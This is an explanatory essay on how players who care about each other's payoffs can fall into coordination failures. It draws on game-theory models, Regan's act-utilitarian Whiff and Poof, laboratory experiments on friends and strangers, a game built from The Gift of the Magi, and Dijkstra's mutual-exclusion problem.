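# How mutual altruism creates coordination failures

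## Games, equilibria and players who care about each other

In economics and game theory, an altruist is someone who values other people's payoffs as well as their own. Altruism often helps a group, since an altruist will accept a small loss to spare someone else a large one. But when people care about one another and each must act on a guess about what the others will do, their altruism can leave them all worse off than selfish people in the same position. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have described several ways this can happen.

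Suppose two friends take a course graded on a curve, so every hour one of them studies makes the other look slightly worse. Each studies less for the other's sake. Their relative standing stays the same, and both learn less than two classmates who didn't care about each other would have. Explaining why neither friend starts studying more requires some terms from game theory.

### Payoff tables and equilibria

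In game theory, a game is any situation in which what each person gets depends on everyone's choices. A payoff table lists every combination of choices and what each player gets from it. The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The version below takes its numbers from Alger and Weibull's *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (2017). Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

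| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| Row defects | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |

These are material payoffs, meaning what a player gets from an outcome (money, marks, years out of prison), excluding any concern for others. By convention, T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator (10), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (8), P is the punishment for mutual defection (4), and S is the sucker's payoff for cooperating while the other player defects (0). Any table with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

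If Column cooperates, Row gets 8 by cooperating and 10 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is better for Row whatever Column does. The same is true for Column, so both defect and each gets 4. This is the game's only equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. Switching to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Total welfare, the sum of all players' material payoffs, would rise from 8 to 16.

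Many games have no dominant strategy, so a player's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. In a coordination game, each player wants to match what the other does. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Both hunters prefer the stag, but a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal expects 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so two sensible people can easily end up with hares.

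The game has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies, where players choose at random with fixed probabilities. If each hunter goes for the stag with probability 3/4, the other expects a payoff of 3 from either choice and has no reason to change. The hunters then fail to match three times in eight. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) states that every two-player, two-action coordination game of this sort has two equilibria in which the players match and one in which they sometimes don't. Mismatches become more common when players disagree about where to meet. Suppose a couple want to spend the evening together, and each gets 2 if they meet at their own favourite event, 1 if they meet at the other's and 0 if they are apart. In the mixed equilibrium they end up apart five times in nine, and each expects 2/3, less than the 1 they would get if the couple always went to the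 other's favourite.

In an anti-coordination game, each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. The usual example is chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other and each wants the other to swerve. Chicken is also called hawk-dove or snowdrift, and *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) notes that the class as a whole has no standard name. The prisoner's dilemma above becomes an anti-coordination game if we swap two of its payoffs, so that a lone cooperator gets 4 and two defectors get 0 each. The best reply to a defector is now to cooperate, and the best reply to a cooperator is still to defect. There are two equilibria without randomising, each with one cooperator and one defector, and the payoffs don't determine who takes which role. In the equilibrium with randomising, each player cooperates with probability 2/3, so one time in nine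 both defect and get nothing.

### The altruism weight

To put concern for others into a game, replace each player's material payoff with a utility:

utility = own material payoff + a × the other's material payoff

The number a is the altruism weight. A selfish player has a = 0, and a partial altruist has a between 0 and 1. A full altruist has a = 1, counts everyone equally and so tries to maximise total welfare. A self-effacing player has a above 1 and counts others for more than themselves. With more than two players, a multiplies the sum of everyone else's payoffs. Here is the prisoner's dilemma rewritten from Row's side.

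| Outcome | Row's material payoff | Row's utility | Utility at a = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 8 | (1 + a)R | 12 |
| Only Row cooperates | 0 | S + aT | 5 |
| Only Row defects | 10 | T + aS | 10 |
| Both defect | 4 | (1 + a)P | 6 |

You then look for equilibria in the new table exactly as in the old one, but the original numbers are the right ones for judging the result. In the last column, mutual defection has gone from 4 to 6 although neither player has gained anything. Povey (2014) makes the general point in *The Limits to Altruism* that raising the weight automatically raises everyone's utility, whether or not it changes what they do. Povey therefore adds up material payoffs (called "felicity" in the paper) to decide whether altruism has done any good.

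The formula assumes that payoffs are comparable between people, because "half as much as my own" has no meaning if my units and yours have no common scale. It also assumes that players care about each other's material payoffs, not each other's utilities. If they cared about utilities, my happiness would add to yours, which would in turn add to mine. Povey shows that in the simple two-person case this feedback changes only a multiplier in front of the whole expression, so the relative weights stay the same and the players rank outcomes as before.

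Authors define the weight in different ways, which makes results harder to compare. A common form is (1 − w) times the player's own payoff plus w times the other's. Dividing by 1 − w doesn't change how outcomes compare, so the altruism weight is a = w/(1 − w). A w of 1/5 therefore gives an altruism weight of 1/4, a w of 1/2 describes a full altruist (a = 1), and any higher w describes a self-effacing player. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) collects four such forms and the conversions between them. In the table, "total" includes the player's own payoff, and the last row assumes two players.

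| Utility | Altruism weight a | a when w = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1 − w) own + w × other's | w/(1 − w) | 1 |
| (1 − w) own + w × total | w | 1/2 |
| own + w × total | w/(1 + w) | 1/3 |
| (1 − w) own + w × average | w/(2 − w) | 1/3 |

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), for instance, uses the second form, so its weights carry over unchanged. In another paper, a weight of one half can describe an extremely generous player or a less generous one, depending on the form used.

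### What altruism does to a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose both players have the same weight and both know it. If Row expects Column to cooperate, Row will cooperate too as long as (1 + a)R is at least T + aS. That rearranges to

a ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)

which is the threshold Alger and Weibull give. The top of the fraction is what a defector gains and the bottom is what the other player loses. In the example that is 2 over 8, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once a reaches 1/4. This is a large benefit for not much altruism: players who value the other's dollar at 25 cents can double what both of them get.

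Larger groups need even less altruism to cooperate. If cooperating costs a player c and gives b to each of the other n − 1 players, Apt and Schäfer's result for the many-player dilemma converts to a threshold weight of c/(b(n − 1)) on each other player's payoff. With a cost of 3 and a benefit of 4, the threshold is 3/4 for two players and 3/40 for eleven.

But mutual defection remains an equilibrium when mutual cooperation becomes one. If Row expects Column to defect, cooperating lowers Row's own payoff by 4 and raises Column's by 6. With a = 1/2, Row values Column's gain at only 3, so Row defects. Mutual defection stops being an equilibrium only when a exceeds (P − S)/(T − P), here 2/3. When a is between 1/4 and 2/3, the altruists are in a stag hunt, where each player's best reply is to do what the other does.

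The middle range looks quite different with other payoffs. Alger and Weibull's other example keeps T = 10 and S = 0 but sets R = 6 and P = 2. Mutual defection now stops being an equilibrium at a = 1/4, and mutual cooperation doesn't become one until a = 2/3. At a = 1/2, a player facing a cooperator gets a utility of 9 from cooperating and 10 from defecting, while a player facing a defector gets 5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. The altruists are playing chicken, since each does best by doing the opposite of the other. Partial altruism produces a coordination game when P − S, the loss from cooperating with a defector, is larger than T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and an anti-coordination game when it is smaller.

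All this assumes that the players know each other's weights. In Hashidate's *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), each player knows only their own altruism and has a belief about the other's. When the loss from being exploited is the larger of the two quantities, a player who thinks cooperation more likely needs less altruism to cooperate. The expectation that everyone will cooperate and the expectation that everyone will defect can then both be self-fulfilling, even with the same payoff matrix and the same correct belief about how altruistic people tend to be. This theoretical result implies that two equally altruistic populations could behave in opposite ways, so behaviour may not reveal how altruistic people are.

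Apt and Schäfer prove that if a welfare-maximising outcome is an equilibrium at some level of altruism, it remains one at every higher level up to a = 1. Full altruists all maximise the same total, so none of them can improve on its maximum. The guarantee does not extend to self-effacing players, and it covers only one equilibrium among possibly many. Apt and Schäfer's "selfishness level" measures how much altruism is needed for *some* equilibrium to maximise welfare. By that measure, the first dilemma above is solved at a = 1/4, although mutual defection remains an equilibrium up to a = 2/3.

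### Three things called failure

"Coordination failure" is a loose phrase, and at least three different things go under it.

One is *extra equilibria*, where selfish players have a single equilibrium and altruists have several. This happens in the first prisoner's dilemma at a = 1/2, but it is harmless there because the added equilibrium is better, so the worst that can happen is the outcome selfish players would get anyway. An added equilibrium does harm when it is worse than the selfish one.

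Another coordination failure is *mismatch*, where the players' choices don't fit together, as when one hunter goes for the stag and the other for the hare. This can happen even when every equilibrium without randomising is fine, and even when the players share a goal. In the stag hunt, full altruists value two stag hunters at 8, two hare hunters at 6 and a mixed pair at 3, so the best reply to a hare hunter is still to hunt hare. Altruism helps here, because a full altruist will go for the stag if the partner is at least 3/8 likely to, while a selfish hunter needs 3/4, but altruists still have to guess what their partner will do.

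The most serious is *welfare loss*: total welfare below what selfish players reach in the same game. Neither of the two dilemmas above can produce it, because even a lone cooperator adds to the total (10 against 8 in one, 10 against 4 in the other). Raise P from 4 to 6 in the first dilemma, though, and two defectors have 12 between them while a lone cooperator and a defector have 10. Mutual defection is now an equilibrium even for full altruists, and an altruist who cooperates in the mistaken hope of company makes the total smaller. Selfish players would both have defected and kept their 12. (Where selfish players have several equilibria of their own, the comparison depends on which one you pick.)

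The loss in that last example comes from a mismatch, but altruism can also cause losses without one. Corts (2006) argues in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* that altruism can create coordination problems where selfish players have none, and that partial altruists can end up with less total welfare than selfish players even without a coordination problem.

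## How altruism can add a bad equilibrium

The exam game in Corts's *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* resembles the case of the two friends who study less for each other's sake. Two students each decide whether to study. A student who studies gets a material payoff of 2 whatever the other does. A student who doesn't study gets 0 if the other doesn't study either, and −4 if the other does.

| | Column studies | Column doesn't study |
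|---|---|---|
| Row studies | 2, 2 | 2, −4 |
| Row doesn't study | −4, 2 | 0, 0 |

For selfish students, studying is a dominant strategy, so neither needs to guess what the other will do. Both study, and total welfare is 4, the highest in the table.

Suppose Row cares about Column and expects Column not to study. If Row studies, Row gains 2 but Column loses 4. Row's utility is therefore 2 − 4a from studying and 0 from not studying, so Row does better by not studying when the altruism weight a exceeds 1/2. The same is true for Column, so there is an equilibrium in which neither studies and both get 0. Each holds back to spare the other a loss that the other could avoid by studying. Both studying is also an equilibrium at every weight, because a student who stops while the other continues loses 6 and does the other no good. Altruism has thus added a second equilibrium that is worse for both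 students than the only one selfish students have.

There is also an equilibrium in which the students choose at random. Full altruists care only about the total payoff, which is 4 if both study, −2 if one does and 0 if neither does. If Column studies with probability p, Row expects a total of 4p − 2(1 − p) from studying and −2p from not studying. These are equal when p = 1/4. If both students study with that probability, they both study one time in 16, and exactly one studies six times in 16. The average total is −0.5, or −0.25 each, which is worse than if neither studied. No other shared probability of studying gives a lower average.

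Students fall into this trap only if they are fairly pessimistic about each other. A student with a weight a above 1/2 will study if they think the other is at least (2a − 1)/(2 + 2a) likely to study. This threshold is 1/7 for a weight of 3/4 and 1/4 for a full altruist. So a full altruist will give up on studying only if they are more than 75% sure that the friend won't study, and two friends who put the odds at fifty-fifty will both study. The bad equilibrium is mainly a danger to pairs who have reason to expect it, such as friends who have both taken it easy all term.

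### Which games turn into which

Corts classifies symmetric two-by-two games, where both players have the same two choices and face the same payoffs, and traces how each type changes as altruism rises. Simple arithmetic gives the results for full altruists. Let X be the choice that is better for the players if both make it (studying, in the exam game), and let Y be the other. As before, R is what each gets if both choose X, and P is what each gets if both choose Y. If they choose differently, the one who chose X gets S and the one who chose Y gets T.

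Selfish players may be in a game where X is dominant, a prisoner's dilemma (where Y is dominant), a coordination game or an anti-coordination game. Full altruists care only about the players' total payoff, so their game depends on how S + T, the total when the players choose differently, compares with 2P and 2R, the totals when they choose the same action.

| Selfish players' game | Full altruists' game if S + T is below 2P | If S + T is between 2P and 2R | If S + T is above 2R |
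|---|---|---|---|
| X is dominant | Coordination | X is dominant | Anti-coordination |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination | X is dominant | Anti-coordination |
| Coordination | Coordination | X is dominant | Cannot occur |
| Anti-coordination | Cannot occur | X is dominant | Anti-coordination |

Full altruists are never in a prisoner's dilemma. When S + T lies between 2P and 2R, they both choose X, which gives the highest total. If selfish players in the same game face a prisoner's dilemma, they are certain to choose Y, so altruism is certain to help. This is not certain anywhere else in the table, because selfish players in a coordination or anti-coordination game might both choose X anyway.

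Altruism does worst in the top left of the table, which includes the exam game. Selfish players there get the highest possible total for certain, so altruism can lower it but never raise it. In the top right, altruism can raise or lower the total. For example, if R = 2, P = 0, S = 5 and T = 1, selfish players both choose X and get a total of 4. Full altruists could get 6 if one chose X and the other Y, but they have to coordinate on who chooses which. If both choose Y, each expecting the other to choose X, they get 0.

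As a rises from 0 to 1, a player's best reply to each choice changes at most once. A prisoner's dilemma may become a coordination or an anti-coordination game, as the two dilemmas in the previous section did. A game like the exam game changes type when a passes (S − P)/(P − T), which is a player's gain from being the only one to choose X divided by the other player's resulting loss. In the exam game, this ratio is 2/4. If studying lowered an idle friend's payoff by 20 instead of 4, a weight just above 1/10 would be enough to create the trap.

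Even when altruism doesn't change the type of game, it changes how confident a player must be that their partner will choose X before choosing it themselves. In a coordination game, altruists need less confidence than selfish players if someone who chooses X alone ends up worse off than their partner, like the lone stag hunter. They need more if that person ends up better off than their partner, like the lone studier.

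Corts also claims that partial altruism can lower total welfare even without a coordination problem, but showing this takes a richer game than these. In a symmetric two-by-two game where both selfish players and partial altruists have a dominant strategy, total welfare is never lower with partial altruists than with selfish players.

### Hikers with half an antidote each

Corts judges the worst cases by a looser standard than equilibrium, called rationalizability. A choice is rationalizable if it is the best reply to some belief about the other player's choice, and that belief includes only choices the other player could justify in the same way. To find these choices, you eliminate every choice that is not a best reply to any belief, then repeat with those that remain. This eliminates not studying in the first step for selfish students, but it eliminates nothing for full altruists, because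 each choice is the best reply when the other student makes the same one.

In an equilibrium, the players' expectations about each other are correct. Rationalizability requires only that their expectations be reasonable, so they can be wrong. One altruistic student may study because she expects the other to study, while the other stays idle because he expects her to stay idle. Their total payoff is then −2, lower than in any equilibrium of the game.

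Corts's example of two hikers shows why the choice of standard matters. Each hiker has half an antidote and decides separately whether to keep it or give it to the other. If both keep their halves, each has a 60% chance of survival. If both give their halves away, each has a 70% chance. If only one gives, the hiker with both halves has an 80% chance and the other has no chance.

Selfish hikers face a prisoner's dilemma in which both keep their halves and an average of 1.2 hikers survive. Once a reaches 1/7, giving becomes the best reply to giving, and if both hikers give, the expected number of survivors is 1.4. But keeping remains the best reply to keeping, even for full altruists. If only one hiker gives, the other's chance of survival rises by 20 percentage points and the giver's falls by 60, which reduces the expected number of survivors from 1.2 to 0.8. In the mixed equilibrium, each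 full altruist gives with probability 2/5 and has a 52% chance of survival.

The next table compares the standards for full altruists. The last row is the game in which the players do best by choosing differently.

| Game | Selfish total | Worst equilibrium without randomising | Equilibrium with randomising | Worst rationalizable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | 4 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Hikers (expected survivors) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.04 | 0.8 |
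| Best to choose differently | 4 | 6 | 4.5 | 0 |

Altruists can do worse than selfish players in the exam game by any of these standards. The altruistic hikers do worse than selfish ones only if their choices may fail to match, and in the last game altruists do worse only if they may be mistaken about each other. In three of the ten combinations that can occur in the classification, full altruists' worst rationalizable outcome is below the selfish players' worst. If you count only equilibria without randomising, altruists' worst outcome is lower in just one combination, the exam game's.

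The looser standard is reasonable when two strangers meet once and can't talk, because a mismatch is a real possibility. It is less convincing for friends who face the same choice every week, since they would see their mistake and adjust. The randomising equilibrium is also a poor prediction for them, because if a full altruist thinks the other is even slightly more likely than 1/4 to study, the best reply is to study every time. Corts acknowledges that welfare falls only if the players reach the bad equilibrium, and that most of the changes altruism makes to these games are for the better.

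### Whiff and Poof

Philosophers reached the same problem by asking what would happen if everyone were a utilitarian. According to act-utilitarianism, an act is right if nothing else the person could have done would have had better consequences. Someone who always follows that rule, and measures consequences by total welfare, is a full altruist.

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagines two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button to push or leave alone. The outcome is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. These numbers measure the value of the whole outcome, so the two agents have no conflict of interest. Suppose neither pushes. If either had pushed alone, the value would have fallen from 6 to 0, so each did what act-utilitarianism requires by not pushing. The outcome is still worth 4 less than if both had pushed.

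Regan also proves that the best outcome is always compatible with everyone acting rightly. Nobody can improve on consequences that are already the best possible, which is also why a welfare-maximising outcome is an equilibrium for full altruists. Universal right action is therefore necessary for the best outcome, but the case of Whiff and Poof shows that it isn't sufficient.

A similar argument shows why full altruists are never in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player has a dominant choice. Start from any other set of choices and switch the players to their dominant choices one at a time. No switch can lower the total, because each player is moving to the choice that is best for the total whatever the others do. So no other set of choices can give a higher total than the dominant ones.

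These proofs depend on each agent counting only the difference their own act makes. Regan considers a benefit worth 110 that a hundred people can secure if at least 60 of them take part, while anyone who stays out produces 1 unit alone. The best arrangement is for exactly 60 to take part, for a total of 150. But if people credit themselves with an equal share of the benefit, a 61st person would join for a share of about 1.8 units, even though joining adds nothing to the benefit and loses the unit they would have produced alone. Everyone else would join for the same reason, so altruists who reason this way would leave the best outcome even after reaching it, and the total would fall to 110.

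J. L. Mackie, a philosopher who defended act-utilitarianism, thought that agents like Whiff and Poof would behave "as if their choices were concerted" if they were rational and well-meaning, understood the situation, and knew all this about each other. Regan agrees that both should obviously push. But act-utilitarianism doesn't imply this, because they satisfy it equally well if neither pushes.

If Whiff has no idea what Poof will do, he could treat both possibilities as equally likely. Pushing then has an expected value of 5 and not pushing 3, so Whiff pushes, and so does Poof. Regan shows that this relies on the symmetry of the example. Suppose the outcome is worth 5 when Whiff alone pushes, with everything else unchanged. By the same reasoning, Whiff still pushes, but Poof doesn't, because his expected value is 5.5 for not pushing and 5 for pushing. The result is worth 5, less than if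 neither had pushed.

Another defence assumes that Poof is a perfect utilitarian, who would do the right thing whatever Whiff did. Then Poof will push if Whiff does, so Whiff should push. Regan replies that this treats Whiff's choice as causing Poof's, when neither can influence the other. If an uprising needs 500 people, the same assumption would let a single rebel bring in the other 499 just by acting. We can assume only that Poof does in fact act rightly, and Poof can do that by not pushing when Whiff doesn't push.

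The disagreement extends to Hi-Lo games generally, in which players who choose the same option get a high payoff for one option and a lower payoff for the other. According to Sugden's *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, the philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1975 that players can coordinate in such games without departing from ordinary individual rationality, which Thomas Schelling and D. H. Hodgson had denied.

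Mackie's view is hard to fault as a prediction about sensible people in the simplest cases. A full altruist in Whiff's place would push unless they were more than 5/8 sure that Poof wouldn't. Regan's objection has more force when people have evidence that others are not doing their part, because an altruist who responds only to the evidence will then hold back too. Regan thinks that many everyday cases have this structure, including paying taxes and saving resources in a shortage. Hayward (2023) makes a related criticism in *Doing Our Best*. What a moral agent can achieve often depends on what other moral agents will do, which depends partly on what they think they ought to do. A theory that only requires people to respond to the world as they find it therefore leaves out how they help to make it that way.

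### Friends and strangers in the laboratory

The experiments below use games in which selfish players already have a coordination problem, and compare how well people do with partners they feel more or less close to. None of them tests Corts's effect directly. A direct test would use a game like the exam game, where selfish players have one good equilibrium, and check whether people who care about each other sometimes end up in a worse one.

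Putting people in groups is one way to create closeness. *Group Identity and Social Preferences* (Chen and Li, 2008) found that people matched with a member of their own group showed 47% more charity when their payoff was higher than their match's, and 93% less envy when it was lower, than people matched with a member of another group. They were also more likely to choose the option that maximised total welfare. This gives some support to treating a shared identity as a higher altruism weight.

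Chen and Chen applied this to a minimum-effort game in *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection*. Each of two players chose an effort between 110 and 170 and earned the lower of the two efforts minus three quarters of their own. At 170 each, both earn 42.5 tokens, and at 110 each, both earn 27.5. A player who chooses 170 when their partner chooses 110 loses 17.5, while the partner still earns 27.5. With only the highest and lowest efforts, the game is a stag hunt in which a player who makes the effort alone does worse than their partner, so altruism should help. A player who thinks the partner equally likely to choose 110 or 170 does better at 170 once a exceeds 1/2, the same threshold at which Chen and Chen's theory predicts a shift from low to high effort.

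The experiment had 216 participants, nearly all of them students at the University of Michigan, who played 50 rounds with randomly chosen partners. Some drew a coloured card that put them in the red or the green group. In a stronger version, group members could also chat online while working out whether Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky had painted each of two pictures. The card alone made no significant difference. After the chat, people who played within their own group chose efforts about 24 points higher than control participants, who had no groups. Efficiency, measured from 0 for the lowest possible joint earnings to 1 for the highest, averaged 0.87 in these sessions and 0.65 in the matching control sessions.

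It is less clear that altruism produced the improvement. Chen and Chen fitted a learning model to the choices and estimated how much weight players put on their partner's earnings. In the sessions with chat within the group, the average estimate implies that players valued a stranger's token at nearly five of their own. In one session, the estimate put no weight on a player's own earnings. One control session, where participants had no groups and worked on the paintings alone, had a higher estimate than the average for the chat sessions. The estimates seem to reflect which equilibrium a session reached more than how kind its members were. The chat may have worked partly through reciprocity, since people who asked their group more questions about the paintings later made more effort when playing with its members.

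Expectations could also explain the result. *Measuring "Group Cohesion" to Reveal the Power of Social Relationships* (Gächter, Starmer and Tufano, 2022) found that close-knit groups did much better in games of this kind, and a pre-registered replication supported the finding. The paper's exploratory analysis suggested that the main reason was beliefs about what others would do, rather than concern for others' payoffs. That would make closeness a less reliable remedy, because its effect would depend on what friends expect of each other. In the exam game, friends who expect each other to stay idle have even more reason to stay idle themselves.

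Arnsperger and Varoufakis (2003) argue theoretically in *Toward a Theory of Solidarity* that even a tiny amount of generosity could be enough to bring players to the highest effort in minimum-effort games, provided everyone knows about it. Suppose everyone expects an effort of 4 on a scale from 1 to 10. Each generous player is willing to do slightly more than that. Since everyone foresees this, the expectation rises to slightly more than 4, each player is willing to exceed that too, and so on up to 10, at which point nobody is making a sacrifice.

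The argument works only if players are disposed to make an extra effort even when nobody else does. Altruism in the sense of a positive a isn't enough, because if everyone else stays at 4, one person's extra effort leaves that person worse off and benefits nobody, so even a full altruist wouldn't make it. Arnsperger and Varoufakis also restrict the result to games where people can raise their contributions by very small amounts, and say that it fails in pure coordination games, where no small sacrifice would help anyone. It would also fail in the exam game, because if only one student leaves the bad equilibrium, the other is hurt.

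Friendship helps less when players need to do different things. Chierchia, Tufano and Coricelli (2020), in *The differential impact of friendship on cooperative and competitive coordination*, had people play with friends or strangers in a stag hunt and in an entry game, where the risky option pays off only if the other player doesn't take it. In the stag hunt, friends took the risky option more often than strangers, coordinated better and earned more. In the entry game, they took it less often than strangers, and their advantage shrank or disappeared. Altruism might explain some of this, since entering could spoil things for a friend, but friends may also avoid competing for other reasons.

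In *The dark side of friendship*, Jiménez and Cobo-Reyes (2008) found that strangers coordinated on the efficient equilibrium more often than friends in two coordination games with unequal payoffs. In one game, the worse-off player got the same amount in both equilibria. In the other, that player had to give something up to reach the efficient equilibrium. Altruism is an unlikely cause, especially in the first game, where worse-off players who put any positive weight on their partner's payoff would prefer the efficient equilibrium because it raises that payoff without reducing their own. The paper's subtitle attributes the result to envy. The finding may not be general, as another experimental paper is titled *Social connectedness improves co-ordination on individually costly, efficient outcomes*.

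## Gifts that collide and courtesies that block

In some games, like the entry game where friends lost much of their advantage over strangers, the best outcome is for one person to act and the other to hold back. If they are equally willing to act, or equally willing to give way, kindness doesn't help them decide who should act.

### A game made from *The Gift of the Magi*

Jim and Della, the couple in O. Henry's *The Gift of the Magi* (1905), live on $20 a week. Della has saved for months to buy Jim a Christmas present but has only $1.87. She sells her hair for $20 and spends $21 on a chain for his gold watch. Meanwhile, Jim sells the watch to buy combs for her hair.

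To turn this into a game, suppose selling a treasured possession lowers the seller's payoff by 2. The gift bought with the money raises the other person's payoff by 5, or by nothing if that person has sold the possession the gift goes with. Della's payoff is listed first.

| | Jim sells his watch | Jim keeps his watch |
|---|---|---|
| Della sells her hair | −2, −2 | −2, 5 |
| Della keeps her hair | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

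A selfish Della keeps her hair whatever Jim does, and a selfish Jim keeps his watch. Nobody gives anything, and total welfare is 0.

Full altruists care only about the total, which is 3 if one of them sells, 0 if neither does and −4 if both do. This makes it an anti-coordination game with two pure-strategy equilibria. In each, only one of them gives a gift, and the total is 3. But the presents are secret, so the couple can't settle who will give.

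If Jim sells with probability p, Della expects a total of 3(1 − p) − 4p if she sells and 3p if she keeps. These are equal when p = 0.3. If both sell with that probability, they give one gift 42% of the time, no gifts 49% and two useless gifts 9%. The average total is 0.42 × 3 − 0.09 × 4 = 0.9.

So altruism still helps on average, since selfish players get 0. But the couple average less than the 3 they could have had, and about one Christmas in eleven they end up worse off than a selfish couple. They can't fix this by choosing a better probability. If both sell with probability p, the average total is 6p − 10p², which peaks at 0.9 when p = 0.3. This is an instance of a general result from *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022). When players have interchangeable roles and a common payoff, any shared rule that they can't improve by a small joint change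 is an equilibrium. To do better than 0.9, Jim and Della have to follow different rules.

*Modelling Altruistic Behaviour*, which builds a game from a short story about a self-sacrificing couple, Jim and Della, argues that uncoordinated sacrifice can lead to irrational behaviour. But a couple can end up with two useless gifts without being irrational. In the game, a full altruist will sell a prized possession if they think the other is less than 30% likely to do the same. Jim and Della fit this well enough, since neither seems to have imagined that the other would sell.

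Their altruism might also have been stronger. When the altruism weight a exceeds 2/5, selling is the best reply to a partner who keeps, and each sells with probability (5a − 2)/(5a + 5) in the mixed equilibrium.

| Altruism weight | Chance that each sells | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| 2/5 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.72 | −0.86 |

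Altruism does worse than selfishness on average only when a is above 2.5. Someone who cares only about their partner's payoff never has a reason not to sell, so two such people can easily both sell every year, as the couple does in the story.

The economist John Kay, in an essay also called *The Gift of the Magi*, says that the couple's altruism creates their difficulty but isn't the root of it, because selfish people have coordination problems too. He also doubts that talking would have helped, since each would have insisted on making the sacrifice. Whether they would insist depends on the altruism weight, *a*. Della's utility is 5*a* − 2 if she sells and 5 − 2*a* if Jim does. A partial altruist would rather receive the gift, and a self-effacing player would rather give it. Full altruists don't mind which of them gives, so they could toss a coin to decide.

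Kay also objects that the story isn't a tragedy, because the sacrifices deepened the couple's love. O. Henry calls the two "foolish children" but also the wisest of all who give gifts. Suppose each sacrifice is worth an extra v to the couple as proof of love. Two sacrifices are better than none if v is above 2, but better than one only if v is above 7, which is more than a usable gift is worth. Between those values, Kay is right that the ending is happy, but the couple would have been happier if only one of them had sold.

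O. Henry also suggests that the Magi's gifts may have come with "the privilege of exchange in case of duplication". If Jim and Della could undo both sales at no cost, a collision would leave a total of 0 instead of −4. They could then raise the average total from 0.9 to 1.5 by each selling half the time.

### Two people at a doorway

In the Magi game, selfish players have no trouble coordinating. At a doorway, everyone has trouble. Two people arrive together, and each can go or wait. Going first is worth 2 and going second is worth 1. If both go, they collide, and if both wait, nobody gets through, so either way each gets 0. (Apart from the labels, this is the game of the couple choosing where to spend the evening.)

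If the other person goes with probability p, a selfish player expects 2(1 − p) from going and p from waiting, which are equal when p = 2/3. A player who counts only the other's payoff expects 1 − p from going and 2p from waiting, which are equal when p = 1/3. Full altruists count the total payoff, which is 3 whenever exactly one person goes, so for them p = 1/2.

| Players | Chance that each goes | Both go | Both wait | One goes first |
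|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2/3 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 |
| Full altruists | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Count only the other's payoff | 1/3 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |

Selfish people fail mostly by colliding, while people who care only about each other fail mostly because both wait. The two groups succeed equally often. Full altruists do slightly better than either but still fail half the time, because concern for each other changes how often they go but gives them no way to tell which of them should. With half as much altruism (a = 1/2), people succeed 49% of the time.

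*Exploiter, leader, hero, and martyr* (Rapoport, 1967) names two kinds of people who could help these pairs. Both change their choice alone, and both players gain as a result, but a "leader" gains more than the other player and a "hero" gains less. Two people who are both waiting need a leader, while two who keep colliding need a hero. If both people try to take the role, however, the waiting pair collides and the colliding pair ends up waiting.

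The doorway game is symmetric. If the two people also know the same things and reason in the same way, any argument for one of them to go first is an equally good argument for the other. Sharing a moral rule doesn't help, because if both follow "let the other person go first", neither goes. The same problem can arise even in games where players want to make the same choice. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) considers players who each choose whatever would be best if everyone chose it. If two choices tie by this test and neither stands out, the players may choose differently, which in the paper's example is the worst outcome for both.

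### "After you" in computer programs

Programmers face the doorway problem when several computers share a resource that only one can use at a time, such as a record they all need to update. Dijkstra (1965), in *Solution of a Problem in Concurrent Programming Control*, set out the requirements for a solution. The computers communicate only by reading and writing in a shared memory, and none can assume anything about how fast the others run. The solution must treat them all alike, so none can have permanent priority. A computer that stops while it isn't using the resource must not hold up the rest, which rules out strict turn-taking because the computer whose turn is next may have stopped.

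Dijkstra also required that the computers never postpone the decision forever, whatever their speeds. A program fails if it allows "After you"-"After you" blocking, however improbable. Researchers now test language-model agents for similar deadlocks.

In Dijkstra's solution, each computer has a number, and all of them run the same program. The shared memory holds one computer's number, which any of them can change. A computer that needs the resource reads this number. If it belongs to a computer that doesn't need the resource, the first computer replaces it with its own and checks again. If it belongs to another computer that does need the resource, the first one keeps checking. A computer that finds its own number there raises a flag. It uses the resource if no other computer's flag is up, and otherwise goes back to checking.

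Several computers may write their numbers at nearly the same moment, but the memory handles only one write at a time, so the last number written stays there until that computer has finished. The program treats the computers alike, and the order in which their writes happen to reach the memory singles one out. A ticket machine at a shop counter does the same for customers who arrive together.

### Delays, talk and outside signals

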